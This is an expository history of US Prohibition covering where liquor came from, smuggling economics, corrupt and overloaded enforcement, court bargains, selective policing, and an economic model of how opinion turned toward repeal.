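The Wickersham Commission, which heard from both sides, also thought the ban had done some good. In 1931 it reported that deaths from drink and other signs of alcohol abuse were still well below their old levels, and that very large numbers of people had obeyed the law throughout. But it thought drinking had risen steadily after the first few years. It found well-off people, including business and professional men and their families, drinking in open disregard of the law.

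Working people cut back most. Aaron and Musto estimate that their drinking fell by about half, and think the main reason was that workers couldn't afford alcohol. In 1928 a quart of whiskey cost $7, when the average family earned $2,600 a year, or $50 a week. Beer cost six times as much as it had in 1916. A factory worker who gave up beer because of the price was complying with Prohibition, but he hadn't necessarily consented to it. The fall in drinking is therefore good evidence that the ban affected behavior, but much weaker evidence that people accepted it.

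### Where the liquor came from

The sources changed over the decade. When the government made one of them harder to use, bootleggers turned to another.

Most smuggled liquor was Canadian whisky. Smugglers drove it over the border, hid it in railway freight or landed it in small boats from ships waiting beyond the Coast Guard's reach. The government had nearly 19,000 miles of land and water border to watch. At the busier ports, customs officers usually opened only one case in ten because they couldn't hold up lawful freight. Dockworkers sometimes swapped the cases the officers had picked.

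Better coordination among the federal services cut smuggling at Detroit, but the commission found that shipments elsewhere along the same stretch of river had more than made up for the drop. In July 1930 Canada stopped clearing liquor for export to the United States, but liquor could still get there indirectly. Canada's declared whisky exports to St. Pierre and Miquelon, a small French island group off Newfoundland, had almost quadrupled in five years and were more than the islanders could have drunk.

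Industrial alcohol was a bigger problem in the mid-1920s. Factories needed it for dyes, cosmetics and artificial silk, and drivers needed it as antifreeze. Aaron and Musto note that registered cars and trucks grew from 7.5 million in 1919 to 22 million in 1926, so there was a legitimate reason for output to soar. The law required producers to denature most of this alcohol by adding something to make it undrinkable. Alcohol for certain trades, such as perfume, got a milder treatment that a chemist could undo more easily, and most of the alcohol diverted to drinkers came from this supply.

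In a typical fraud, a perfume company with a genuine permit bought, say, 10,000 gallons of alcohol, used a little to make cologne and sold the rest to bootleggers. It then shipped the cologne to a complicit wholesaler, known as a cover house, with papers showing a much larger quantity. The wholesaler paid the inflated bill, and the books balanced. Prohibition agents had no authority to follow the alcohol beyond its first sale to the manufacturer, so they rarely discovered the missing gallons.

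Estimates of the amount diverted vary widely. Emory Buckner, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, told Congress that bootleggers had sold 60 million gallons in 1925, though he was probably asking for a bigger budget. For the year ending June 1930, after the government had tightened the permits, the director of Prohibition estimated 9 million proof gallons (gallons of spirits at 50 percent alcohol), and a statistician estimated 15 million. Divided among about 123 million Americans, those last two amounts would have replaced only 5 to 8 percent of the spirits the average American drank before the war.

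By then stills were the main source. Moonshiners had worked in the Appalachians since the first federal whiskey tax in 1791. The government seized 2,375 stills in 1913, and federal and state officers together seized more than twelve times as many in 1929. Some of the new stills were as large as the old legal distilleries, and bootleggers had found ways to age whiskey quickly.

Many distillers used corn sugar, which fermented cleanly without a telltale smell. Production of corn sugar grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and the commission thought most of it went into whiskey. Corn sugar was legal, as were the malt syrup and grapes that people used for homemade beer and wine. The producers of these ingredients were mostly law-abiding people, who now had a financial reason to hope enforcement would fail.

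Illegal beer often came from breweries with a permit to make near beer, the weak drink that the law allowed. These breweries made near beer by brewing ordinary beer and then removing the alcohol, so there was always real beer in the tanks. An employee only had to run a hose to a tank, fill kegs labeled as near beer and send them out. If the government canceled a brewery's permit, inspectors lost their right to enter without a search warrant, and the evidence they needed to get one was hard to find from outside.

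Smaller brewers worked in cellars, where they added yeast to wort they had bought, the sugary liquid that becomes beer. Because wort contained no alcohol, its makers could sell it freely. One state taxed it, and the tax returns showed that buyers used almost all of it for beer.

People also made liquor at home. Home brewing had declined by 1931, according to the commission, because it was a nuisance, the beer was poor and whiskey had become cheap. Home winemaking lasted longer. Companies sold bricks of dried grape concentrate with a warning not to dissolve one in water and leave the jug in a cupboard for twenty days, because it would turn into wine. The government made little effort to stop home production. The commission thought enforcement would require agents to invade too many homes and would anger people more than it was worth. It admitted that leaving home producers alone meant giving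 up that part of the law.

The permits for doctors and clergy were a smaller source of diverted liquor. Congress limited each doctor to 100 liquor prescriptions in ninety days. Some druggists bought whole books of signed prescriptions and used them to cover ordinary sales. Others mixed prescription whiskey with bootleg liquor so they could sell more than their records showed. According to Thornton, doctors and hospitals sold twice as much liquor in 1931 as in 1923. Sacramental wine had caused trouble at times, but the commission no longer thought it a serious problem.

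### Why whiskey gained on beer

Historians agree that beer drinking collapsed and that spirits made up a larger share of what people drank, reversing a long trend toward beer. They disagree about whether Americans drank more spirits than before the ban. Thornton says they did, while Blocker says the volume never returned to its old level.

The reason is that beer is mostly water. Whiskey at 45 percent alcohol has nine times as much alcohol per gallon as beer at 5 percent. A bootlegger with a truck that held 100 gallons could carry $2,800 worth of whiskey at 1928 prices, or $320 worth of beer. The truck was equally easy to spot either way, and he faced similar penalties if the police stopped it. To bring in as much money with beer, he would have had to make almost nine trips and risk getting caught each time.

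That extra risk raised the price of beer more than the price of whiskey. The 1928 prices in the table come from Aaron and Musto. The earlier prices are calculated from their statement that, in twelve years, beer became six times as expensive and whiskey four times.

| | Beer | Whiskey |
|---|---|---|
| Quart, about 1916 | 13 cents | $1.75 |
| Quart, 1928 | 80 cents | $7.00 |
| Ounce of pure alcohol, about 1916 | 8 cents | 12 cents |
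| Ounce of pure alcohol, 1928 | 50 cents | 49 cents |

Before Prohibition, getting drunk on beer cost about a third less than getting drunk on whiskey. By 1928 beer was no longer cheaper, and whiskey was easier to hide.

Thornton calls this an example of the "Iron Law of Prohibition", legalization campaigner Richard Cowan's term for stricter enforcement leading to stronger drugs. The commission found gangs making fortunes from beer in several large cities, so Thornton goes too far when he says that almost everything people drank in these years was spirits or fortified wine. Although beer was hard to hide, gangs that had bribed the police didn't need to hide it.

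### How one boat in five could pay

The prices in the table overstate how much more expensive liquor became, because general inflation between the two periods was about 75 percent, according to Dills and Miron. Adjusted for inflation, beer cost roughly 3.4 times as much as before and whiskey 2.3 times. They add that the cheapest liquor on Warburton's lists cost less than it had before the ban, even without that adjustment. If many people bought the cheapest liquor, this would help explain why they didn't cut back more.

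The Wickersham Commission used prices to judge enforcement, since cutting off the supply should have made liquor scarce and expensive. But it found good whiskey on sale nearly everywhere at prices people with money could afford, and cheap, bad liquor for everyone else. Raids sometimes raised local prices, but only temporarily.

Yet whiskey still sold for far more than it cost to make, and the difference covered many losses. The commission reported that organized smugglers could make a profit if they landed one boatload in five. For example, a smuggler who sent out five boats, each carrying 1,000 quarts that cost him $1 a quart, would spend $5,000 on whiskey. If only one boat arrived, its load would sell for $7,000 at the 1928 price of $7 a quart. The cost and the size of the boats are invented, and a real smuggler would have had to share the $7 with a retailer.

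| Boats that land | Sales | Cost of the whisky | Left for boats, crews, bribes and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $28,000 | $5,000 | $23,000 |
| 1 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Even if the Coast Guard stops four boats, the smuggler has $2,000 left to pay his crews and put toward new boats. At the old price of $1.75 a quart, he would have lost $3,250. He can also afford large bribes, because getting a second boat ashore brings him another $7,000. An enlisted man in the Coast Guard, at $36 a month, needed more than sixteen years to earn that much in cash pay.

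The smuggler can survive better enforcement. If the Coast Guard stops so many smugglers that whisky becomes scarce and the price rises to $10, his one successful boat leaves him $5,000 instead of $2,000. He would go out of business only if the Coast Guard stopped nearly every boat or his customers refused to pay.

Distillers on land also counted the stills they expected to lose as a business expense, and quickly replaced them. If the police caught their workers, the distillers paid for lawyers and fines, supported the families of those in prison, and hired the men back when they got out.

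### Poison in the industrial alcohol

The government had required denaturing since 1906, when Congress exempted industrial alcohol from the liquor tax and needed to stop people from drinking it untaxed. Some of the additives only tasted foul, but others were poisonous, including methanol (wood alcohol), which can blind or kill. Before 1920 few people had much reason to drink denatured alcohol, because they could buy whiskey legally.

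Under Prohibition, bootleggers bought or stole millions of gallons of industrial alcohol and tried to remove the additives. The commission said that a skilled chemist with good equipment could recover drinkable alcohol from almost any mixture. Some bootleggers had no such chemist, and customers could not tell from the bottle whether the additives had been properly removed. Officials knew that people were drinking diverted alcohol but still required manufacturers to add poison to it, a policy the humorist Will Rogers described as murder "by the quart."

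The number of deaths from poisoned liquor is uncertain. Thornton quotes a historian who counted 1,064 in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. Aaron and Musto cite census figures showing that deaths from wood or denatured alcohol peaked at 369 in 1920 and then stayed almost constant.

The larger numbers probably include people who drank too much. In a country of about 115 million, 4,154 deaths is 3.6 per 100,000, close to the 1927 rate of 4.0 for all alcoholism deaths. The census figures may be too low, since doctors could easily have recorded a drinker's death as alcoholism without testing for methanol. But the census figures also include people who drank wood alcohol that had never been in a government formula. The denaturing rules may have killed hundreds of people a year, but these figures don't show that they killed thousands. The victims were probably mostly poor, because people with money could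 buy imported whisky.

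## Why did enforcement fail, and how was it corrupted?

The federal government relied on a small force of badly paid agents to enforce Prohibition, many of whom owed their jobs to politicians. Some took bribes, and most didn't stay long. Their cases overwhelmed the federal courts, which cleared the backlog by offering small fines in exchange for guilty pleas. Bootleggers paid and went back to work. The agents also needed help from state and city police, who often gave little and in some cities were on the bootleggers' payroll. The government fixed some of these problems after 1927, but by then the early years had turned many people against the law.

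### The Wickersham Commission

Much of the evidence comes from the Wickersham Commission, which Hoover set up in 1929 under George Wickersham, a former attorney general. Hoover (1931) listed the other ten members in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Report of the National Commission*. They included three federal judges, the dean of Harvard Law School and the president of Radcliffe College.

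The commission had no power to compel testimony, but everyone it asked gave a statement. It heard from Prohibition officials, prosecutors, police chiefs, doctors, employers, union leaders and campaigners on both sides. It also had federal surveys of conditions in nearly every state. Many witnesses were officials describing their own work. They had reason to blame small budgets or other agencies, but little reason to exaggerate corruption in their own ranks.

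The report, published in January 1931, found enforcement unsatisfactory in the country as a whole, opposed repeal and recommended more effort. But in their separate statements, two of the eleven members wanted outright repeal, five wanted to revise the amendment to allow some sales, and four wanted to give Prohibition a further trial. The White House released the summary, which stressed the opposition to repeal, a day before the full text. Hoover told Congress that a large majority opposed repeal. Nine of the eleven did, but seven wanted to revise or repeal the amendment.

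### Jobs for political friends

Congress first gave enforcement to the Bureau of Internal Revenue, which collected taxes. Its commissioner warned in 1919 that no law could work without the help of law-abiding people, and he asked churches, civic groups and even opponents of the amendment to support this one. The Wickersham Commission found that he got very little help. The groups that had campaigned for Prohibition mostly stopped trying to persuade the public and relied on the government to force people to comply.

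The bureau had less than three months to build a national force between the passage of the Volstead Act and the start of the ban. The Act exempted the bureau's agents from civil service rules, so politicians could reward their supporters with the jobs. Dry organizations also pressed for their own candidates. In July 1920, 839 of the 943 agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year.

The commission's figures show how the force changed. The spending figures include the narcotics unit, which received about a tenth of the money. Turnover is the share of enforcement jobs vacated and refilled during the year.

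| Fiscal year | Employees | Enforcement turnover | Dismissed for cause | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 96% | 194 | $7.0 million |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 24% | 182 | $10.5 million |
| 1928 | 3,846 | 34% | 197 | $12.9 million |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 23% | 85 | $14.9 million |

About a third of these employees were clerks, administrators and others outside the enforcement group. In 1930 that group had 2,836 people, or one for every 43,000 Americans. Lincoln Andrews, a retired general who took charge of enforcement in 1925, found only 280 men patrolling the Canadian and Mexican land borders.

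The leadership changed as often as the staff. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the 48 posts of state Prohibition director. An agent who expected his boss to be replaced within months, and perhaps to lose his own job at the same time, had little reason to start a year-long investigation.

By mid-1930 the government had made 17,972 appointments to the Prohibition service and had dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one for every eleven appointed. The causes included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery, perjury and breaking the Prohibition law. The commission said nobody could tell how many others had done the same without being caught. Few of those dismissed went to court. By early 1926 the service had removed 875 employees for cause, but in roughly the same period only 148 had been convicted of any crime, including drunkenness.

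Fiorello LaGuardia (1926), a New York congressman who opposed the ban, told the Senate that Americans drank at least a million quarts of liquor a day. He thought a trade that large could not exist without the knowledge, and probably the help, of the officials who were supposed to stop it. His figure was a guess, but the commission agreed with his conclusion, calling it common knowledge that agents had connived at the import and manufacture of large amounts of liquor.

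Honest agents also lost cases. In the early years they often made arrests without enough evidence or searched places illegally, and judges threw the cases out. Agents tried to make many arrests, although prosecutors needed a few well-prepared cases against important bootleggers. Some agents looked so disreputable that jurors paid little attention to their testimony.

### Pressure on the permit system

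Permits gave politicians another way to interfere. A company with a permit to withdraw industrial alcohol could make a fortune by selling some of it to bootleggers, so a permit was worth paying for. When an official refused or tried to cancel a permit, or began investigating a large fraud, the company often went to a local politician, who pressed the enforcement office to drop the matter.

In some districts, a company that lost its permit could also expect help from the courts. Officials held their own hearings on whether to revoke permits. These followed court methods in some places and had no settled procedure in others, even though the decision could ruin a large business. Federal judges who distrusted the hearings tended not to uphold the results, and the commission found that this distrust lasted after the hearings had improved.

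By 1930 the permit system worked much better. Fewer than thirty companies, with about fifty plants, held permits to produce industrial alcohol, and since 1928 the government had limited how much they could make. It had also closed most of the independent denaturing plants, few of which had ever been honest businesses.

But inspectors still couldn't supervise production properly. The law required an inspector at every plant and locks on every outlet, but modern plants ran too fast for the required tests, and checking the plants' reports took more chemistry and physics than most inspectors knew. The commission thought the real safeguard was the honesty of the few large producers. It saw no reason to doubt their honesty so far, but it worried that bootleggers would turn back to industrial alcohol if the government cut off their other supplies.

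### Philadelphia

Philadelphia shows how bribery worked inside a city police force. In late 1923 President Calvin Coolidge asked Smedley Butler, a much-decorated Marine general, to take leave and become the city's director of public safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Raising a toast on anniversary of Prohibition* (2008), he terrorized gangsters and gamblers who had moved freely through places like the Union League and the Ritz-Carlton. He also clashed with the mayor and William Vare's Republican machine. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia reports that many people thought his honesty had hastened his departure in December 1925. He called Philadelphia a "cesspool" as he left.

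The Inquirer repeats a story that policemen then paid bribes to join Butler's old enforcement unit, because its members could collect bribes from bootleggers. An October 1928 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past also describes policemen offering large sums for a transfer to units where graft was plentiful. If both accounts are right, policemen expected to collect more in bribes than they spent to get these posts.

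In the summer of 1928, after a series of gang murders, Judge Edwin Lewis ordered a grand jury to investigate bootlegging and police corruption. Lewis said that everyone had known for two years that bootleggers gathered on one of the city's main streets, but he had seen only one bootlegger in his four years on the bench.

Investigators searched the former offices of Max "Boo Boo" Hoff, a boxing promoter whose gang had posed as an investment company, and found three wheelbarrow loads of accounts. According to Time's *Corruption*, the accounts showed that a single distilling plant had paid the police $29,400 in five months, or $5,880 a month. A new federal Prohibition agent earned $2,300 a year. The accounts listed one police official at $800 a month, and an entry for $10,000 read "to head cop". The October newspaper report put the police's total income from liquor bribes at £200,000 a year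 or more, about $1 million.

On the night of September 27, the district attorney, John Monaghan, questioned a group of policemen for four hours. Papers Past's *Police Arrested* reports that he then had a captain and 22 other officers arrested for extortion, bribery and conspiracy. Time reported that the mayor, Harry Mackey, moved about 4,800 policemen to new precincts without warning, which meant that a bootlegger who had been paying the policemen on his street would have to bribe new ones. By Election Day, eleven weeks into the investigation, Monaghan had arrested more than 40 policemen and racketeers, according to Time's *Blinks of Philadelphia*.

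The mayor, the district attorney and the judge involved in the investigation all belonged to Vare's machine, and Time wondered whether the cleanup was partly meant to improve the machine's image. Monaghan also gave many of his figures to the press before any trial had tested them. But according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, the grand jury found that more than a million gallons of liquor had reached the city within a few months, much of it from diverted industrial alcohol. It is hard to see how so much could have passed through the streets without the police noticing. The encyclopedia adds that some of the trade moved across the river to Camden, New Jersey, as Philadelphia became stricter.

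Philadelphia was an extreme case, but the Wickersham Commission found police corruption in cities and towns of every size. It pointed out that the liquor trade had also bribed officials before 1920. Prohibition made the bribery more common and extended it to services that had previously been above suspicion.

### How a penalty became a business cost

Before Prohibition, the federal courts mostly handled large and serious cases. Prohibition brought them the kind of minor cases that police courts handled. Liquor prosecutions rose sevenfold in the first five years, and in 1930 the courts finished nearly eight times as many Prohibition cases as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914.

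Prosecutors in the big cities said they could keep up only by bargaining. Defendants pleaded guilty to minor offenses in exchange for light penalties, and the courts avoided trials. This is why more than eight-ninths of liquor convictions in fiscal year 1930 were guilty pleas. Across all federal courts, 41.4 percent of convictions led to prison or jail, but in three crowded urban districts the figures were 6.3, 5.0 and 3.9 percent.

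The Wickersham Commission said that these bargains let bootlegging organizations count the protection of their workers as overhead, like rent. To take an invented example, suppose the police arrest a distillery worker four times a year. Each time he pleads guilty, and his employer pays a $100 fine and $150 for a lawyer, for a total of $1,000 a year. If the distillery sells $1,000 worth of whiskey a week, the employer is paying about 2 percent of his sales, less than many businesses pay in tax. A small, certain penalty can therefore be easier to bear than a rare, severe one.

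A small fine also protected the employer from his own workers. A worker facing a year in prison might name his employer in return for a shorter sentence, but he had no reason to talk if the employer would pay his fine. The commission complained that enforcement seldom reached the heads of the business, who supplied the money and often lived far from the still.

State courts could be even more lenient. In St. Louis in 1926, prosecutors brought 670 cases for minor liquor offenses. Nearly 490 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but the authorities carried out only 30 sentences. Judges suspended 93 percent of the fines. Four people went to jail, none for more than 60 days.

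The crowds at the courthouse also led to corruption. Emory Buckner, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, told the Senate in 1926 that at least 50,000 bartenders, peddlers, waiters and "fixers" passed through the corridors of New York's Federal Building each year. The fixers bought jurors and paid witnesses to forget things. Papers Past's *Serious Charges Made* reports that Buckner had heard they bribed jurymen in the toilets.

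Prosecutors avoided jury trials by asking judges to padlock speakeasies as nuisances. In New Jersey, one federal judge signed orders against 25 speakeasies in 21 minutes, according to a newspaper item listed in *Historical Articles*, a collection of clippings about the federal court there. But bootlegging organizations opened new outlets as fast as the courts closed the old ones. The commission said padlocking gave "an appearance of enforcement without the reality."

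Even so, many people went to prison. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from 5,268 in June 1921 to 14,115 in June 1930. At the five main federal institutions, 4,296 of the 12,332 long-term prisoners had broken liquor laws. They were the largest group, followed by drug offenders and car thieves. If few prisoners in 1921 were liquor offenders, such offenders account for about half of the increase. These figures leave out people serving shorter sentences in county jails.

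### States that stopped helping

The drafters of the Eighteenth Amendment expected that, under concurrent enforcement, the states and the federal government would each act when the other failed to. In practice, each had a reason to leave the work to the other. The commission found that even states with old prohibition laws began to treat enforcement as a federal responsibility.

On May 31, 1923, New York's legislature repealed the state's enforcement law. The federal ban still applied there, but local police had no state offense to charge and cases had to go to federal court. New York City, the country's largest, therefore depended on a few federal agents and on Buckner's crowded building. Montana repealed its law in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930. The federal investigator who surveyed Wisconsin wrote that people commonly thought of the state as a Gibraltar of the wets,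 according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *The federal government investigates prohibition enforcement in Wisconsin, 1929*.

A state's refusal to pass an enforcement law didn't always mean that its police refused to cooperate. Maryland never passed one, and its governor openly opposed the amendment, but the federal prosecutor there reported that policemen constantly gave him information, and that detectives helped find offenders and held them until federal agents arrived. New York's police also continued to give a good deal of help. Some federal officials got more help than they expected by being tactful.

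Many states passed enforcement laws but did not fund them. At the 1926 Senate hearings, the lawyer for Prohibition's opponents said that all but two states had passed such laws, but only one or two had set aside any money for the work. His statement, reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, is probably an exaggeration, since Virginia alone had spent considerable sums every year. But the commission saw the same pattern. Illinois had passed a strict law and then stopped funding it, and by 1930 a federal survey called the state's enforcement a breakdown.

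Federal officials once tried to prosecute only the smugglers and large distillers and leave the speakeasies to the states. This failed where a state had no prohibition law of its own, because nobody would have prosecuted the speakeasies there. Small cases were also useful to federal prosecutors, because the heavier penalties for a second offense required a first conviction.

### Harsher penalties, car searches and wiretaps

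Congress and the courts responded by giving enforcers more power. The Increased Penalties Act of March 1929, or Jones Law, set a new maximum sentence of five years for liquor offenses. Congress told judges to distinguish between "casual and slight" violations and habitual selling, but left them to decide how to tell the two apart.

The new law encouraged the bargaining that had weakened the old one. A crime that carries five years in prison requires a grand jury indictment, which takes time, while a prosecutor can charge a minor offense himself. Prosecutors with thousands of cases waiting therefore mostly charged minor offenses, and defendants pleaded guilty to those. A defendant before a strict judge in a quieter district might go to prison for years for an offense that brought only a small fine in the next district. The commission said these gross inequalities had made the law harder to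 administer, and counted unequal sentences among the public's reasons for resenting it.

The Supreme Court had meanwhile made it easier to search cars. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), Prohibition agents in Michigan had stopped a car on the road from Detroit to Grand Rapids, cut open the seats without a warrant and found 68 bottles of whiskey and gin. The Court upheld the search because a driver could leave before an officer could get a warrant. Agents still needed probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the car held liquor, but they could now decide on the spot whether they had it.

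*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) concerned Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant whose smuggling business employed at least fifty people. Federal agents listened to his telephone calls for months without a warrant, though wiretapping was a crime in Washington State. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, five to four. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not entered or searched anything, because they tapped the wires outside the defendants' homes and offices. Justice Brandeis, who had voted to uphold the strict definition of liquor in 1920, dissented, arguing that a government that breaks the law teaches its citizens to despise the law.

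The two rulings helped agents catch people whom ordinary policing usually missed, including those in large organizations like Olmstead's. But they also affected people who had nothing to do with bootlegging. Checking the roads thoroughly for liquor meant stopping ordinary drivers. Some states gave their officers even wider powers to search vehicles, and the public blamed Prohibition for what both state and federal officers did.

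More than 1,500 officers and civilians died in clashes over enforcement between 1920 and 1930, according to an essay that Brewminate reprinted from the Newberry Library. The commission said that shootings alienated thoughtful citizens even when the agents were justified, and that some of the law's supporters made matters worse by publicly approving of killings and illegal raids. People who had obeyed the law without liking it began to oppose it.

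### Who went to jail

The historian Lisa McGirr argues in her book *The War on Alcohol* that the usual story of speakeasies and failure leaves out the people who were arrested. In Bunk's *A New History of Prohibition*, an interview about the book, she says enforcement was selective but "very, very real" for poor people, immigrants and African Americans.

*Racism Runs Dry* (Garb, 2017), a review of McGirr's book, reports that McGirr cites several studies finding that police targeted working-class homes at significantly higher rates than the homes of the well-off. Small rural bootleggers spent years in federal prison while large producers kept their profits. In Chicago, a mayor's "zero-tolerance" campaign more than doubled the cases in the city's district courts between 1923 and 1924. A review from the Society for U.S. Intellectual History adds that federal investigators concentrated on small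 sellers, who tended to be working-class members of ethnic minorities and could not afford bribes.

Some of this bias didn't require prejudice. The Wickersham Commission noted that small offenders were easier to catch, and that a judge could padlock a speakeasy more easily than a large hotel with influential owners. Home searches also fell mostly on people of moderate means. A worker who saw the police raid his neighbor and leave the hotel alone would still conclude that the law was aimed at people like him.

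In other places the prejudice was open. The Ku Klux Klan, a white Protestant supremacist organization that grew to between two and five million members in the 1920s, recruited by promising to clean up bootlegging where the police had failed. According to the Newberry Library, ministers and businessmen in Williamson County, a coal-mining area of southern Illinois, formed a Law Enforcement League and targeted Italian Catholic immigrants. The federal Prohibition commissioner authorized the League's raids.

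On December 22, 1923, three federal agents deputized five hundred men, most of them Klansmen, who raided more than a hundred places in one night. Two weeks later, raiders stole property and planted evidence in the homes of Italian families in the town of Herrin. The families appealed to the Italian consulate, and the state sent in the National Guard. Federal officials promised no more raids, but in February more than a thousand men carried out new ones, arrested at least 138 people and marched them through a street lined with Klan supporters. More than a third of the county's immigrants and their children eventually left, as did at least a quarter of its Black residents.

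The national evidence on immigrants is less clear. In Carnegie Council's *The Crack-Up* (2019), McGirr herself cites a study by the social scientist Edith Abbott, which found that the foreign-born were less likely than the native-born to be arrested, including for liquor offenses. She uses it to rebut the drys, including a group that had claimed foreigners made up 75 percent of liquor-law violators. But the finding also means that immigrants were not arrested more often overall. The police may still have treated immigrant neighborhoods more harshly, and the American-born children of immigrants would have counted as native-born. The evidence that enforcement was hardest on the poor is stronger, because even the commission, which was trying to save the law, largely agreed.

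### Was the law ever given a fair trial?

Supporters of Prohibition admitted most of these failures but blamed how the government had run it. One told the U.S. Congress in April 1926 that enforcement had "never had a fair trial" because of political patronage, leaks from the permit system and officials who ignored violations. The proposed remedy was to strengthen the law and enforce it properly.

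Congress had spent very little on enforcement. The whole Prohibition Bureau cost about $15 million in 1930, or 12 cents per American. Monaghan estimated that Philadelphia's bootleggers alone had deposited $10 million in local banks in a year. Nearly everyone who had studied the question told the Wickersham Commission that the force was much too small. One state police chief wanted 1,000 federal agents for his state, when the whole country had about 1,500. The director of Prohibition asked for only 500 more, partly because he could not train people any faster. The commission recommended 60 percent more agents and twice as many special investigators.

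If every state had needed 1,000 agents, their starting pay would have totaled about $110 million a year. That was seven times the bureau's budget, but only about 3 percent of federal spending and far less than the billions the wets' lawyer had predicted. The country could have afforded it, but Congress never voted for anything close to that much money, even though it had passed Prohibition by more than two-thirds in both houses.

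The drys could also point to improvements when the government ran the bureau better. In 1927 Congress put the agents under civil service rules and made those already in the job take an examination. Of those who took it, 59 percent failed, and replacing them took until the end of 1929. The bureau began training its key staff in the autumn of 1927, and in July 1930 enforcement moved from the Treasury to the Department of Justice. Dismissals for cause fell from 197 in 1928 to 85 in 1930 while the staff grew, and judges and prosecutors came to trust the agents more.

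Liquor remained easy to buy, even in Virginia, where the state strongly supported enforcement. Virginia had been dry since before the war, and its own enforcement department cooperated fully with an unusually capable federal administrator. State officials said their system was as efficient as they could make it at a practical cost. Yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years, and the supply of liquor kept growing. Enforcement worked best in the countryside of states that had long been dry, where fewer people wanted to break the law. In Kansas, which had banned liquor for fifty years, a 1930 federal survey found conditions "fairly normal" in 101 of 105 counties. The exceptions were the main cities and the mining districts.

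## What changed public opinion and brought repeal?

Many Americans turned against Prohibition after seeing what enforcement led to, and the Depression then gave Congress a reason to end it quickly. The economist García-Jimeno argues that voters learned from the murders that followed enforcement. His account fits the election returns fairly well, although other economists doubt that Prohibition raised the total number of murders. The need for tax revenue better explains when repeal came than why people wanted it. In March 1932 the House of Representatives refused to take up a proposal to return control of liquor to the states. Eleven months later, almost the same members voted for repeal by more than two to one.

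### A model of how cities changed their minds

Moral views change slowly, yet the country wrote Prohibition into the Constitution and took it out again within fourteen years. In the 2016 Econometrica version of his study, García-Jimeno explains this by separating how much voters mind other people's drinking, which is their moral view, from how much crime they believe the ban will cause when the police enforce it. In his model, a person's moral view stays fixed, but the belief about crime can change. A man who hated saloons could therefore vote dry in 1918 and wet in 1933 without changing his moral view of drinking.

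García-Jimeno's 2011 draft describes the model step by step. The state or the nation imposes the ban. A city can't refuse it, but a majority of the city's voters decides how much to spend on police. More policing means less drinking, which pleases people with strict moral views, but it leaves less money for other public services. Under a ban it also causes violence, because illegal sellers can't take their disputes to court and have large profits to fight over. In simplified form,

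extra crime under the ban = θ × liquor that enforcement keeps off the market.

Here θ (theta) is the amount of violence that results from each unit of liquor the police suppress. Nobody knows its value when the ban begins. At the end of each year, people see how many murders the city had and how strict its police were. They revise their estimate of θ, then vote on the next year's police budget.

How much people revise their estimate of the ban's harm depends on how strictly their city enforced it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people in two cities expect half an extra murder a year for every 10 percent of the liquor supply that the police cut off, but think they could easily be wrong by one murder. The true number is 2.5. In both cities, the yearly number of murders also varies by about four by chance.

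| | Strict city | Lax city |
|---|---|---|
| Share of liquor supply cut off | 40% | 10% |
| Extra murders that people expect | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extra murders that enforcement causes | 10 | 2.5 |
| Estimate per 10% cut, before the year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate per 10% cut, after the year | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the strict city, a chance variation of four murders could throw off the estimate by one murder per 10 percent. That matches the uncertainty people started with, so they give the new evidence and their old belief equal weight. In the lax city, the same variation could throw off the estimate by four murders per 10 percent. The calculation squares these errors, so the new evidence gets only one-seventeenth of the weight. People in a city that ignores the ban therefore learn little about how many murders enforcing it would cause.

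The model also assumes that a city can't fully separate policing liquor from policing other crime. In a city with many drinkers, gangs fight over a large market. Voters there might want the police to leave the speakeasies alone, but they still need officers to deal with the gangs. Those officers then disrupt the liquor trade, which leads to more violence. Cities with many drinkers therefore suffer the most from a law they never wanted, and the model predicts that opinion will turn against it most sharply there.

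### What the city records show

García-Jimeno tested the model on 66 cities, from one of about 51,000 people to New York, with 5.6 million. He used police budgets, liquor laws, arrests for drunkenness and homicide counts from federal death records. He estimated how wet each city was by combining its shares of Catholics, Lutherans, Jews and Orthodox Christians with its shares of immigrants, Black residents and people aged 15 to 44.

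García-Jimeno concluded that enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15 percent. In a city with 80 murders a year, that would mean 12 more. As voters learned this, cities eased their enforcement, and the alcohol market recovered to 60 percent of its pre-Prohibition size. That is at the bottom of the range Miron and Zwiebel had estimated from deaths and arrests.

Votes on liquor support the prediction about wet places. García-Jimeno's *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* (2016) compares referendums held before Prohibition with votes held late in the period or on repeal. In the average county, the wet share of the vote rose by about 13 percentage points. The rise was about 6 points larger in counties one standard deviation wetter than average, meaning clearly but not extremely wet. The swing was therefore larger in places where many people had probably disliked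 the law from the start.

The supplement also examines whether the ban made people want less alcohol. Before 1920, arrests for drunkenness in dry cities fell further when the neighboring states went dry too. A neighboring state's ban can make alcohol harder to get, but it shouldn't change how much people want it. García-Jimeno therefore concludes that people drank less because the supply had shrunk, not because they wanted alcohol less. The pattern is clear across more than 230 cities but disappears in the smaller group of 66.

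His estimate of 15 percent depends heavily on the model. A simpler comparison of the 66 cities shows homicide rates below their usual level in the first five years of a ban, above it in most of the next nine, and below it again after that. The largest rise, in the eighth year, was 2.4 murders per 100,000 people, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 7. The difference between wet and dry cities is more certain. By the ninth year, a city that scored 10 points higher on his 100-point scale of wetness had gained about 3.3 more murders per 100,000.

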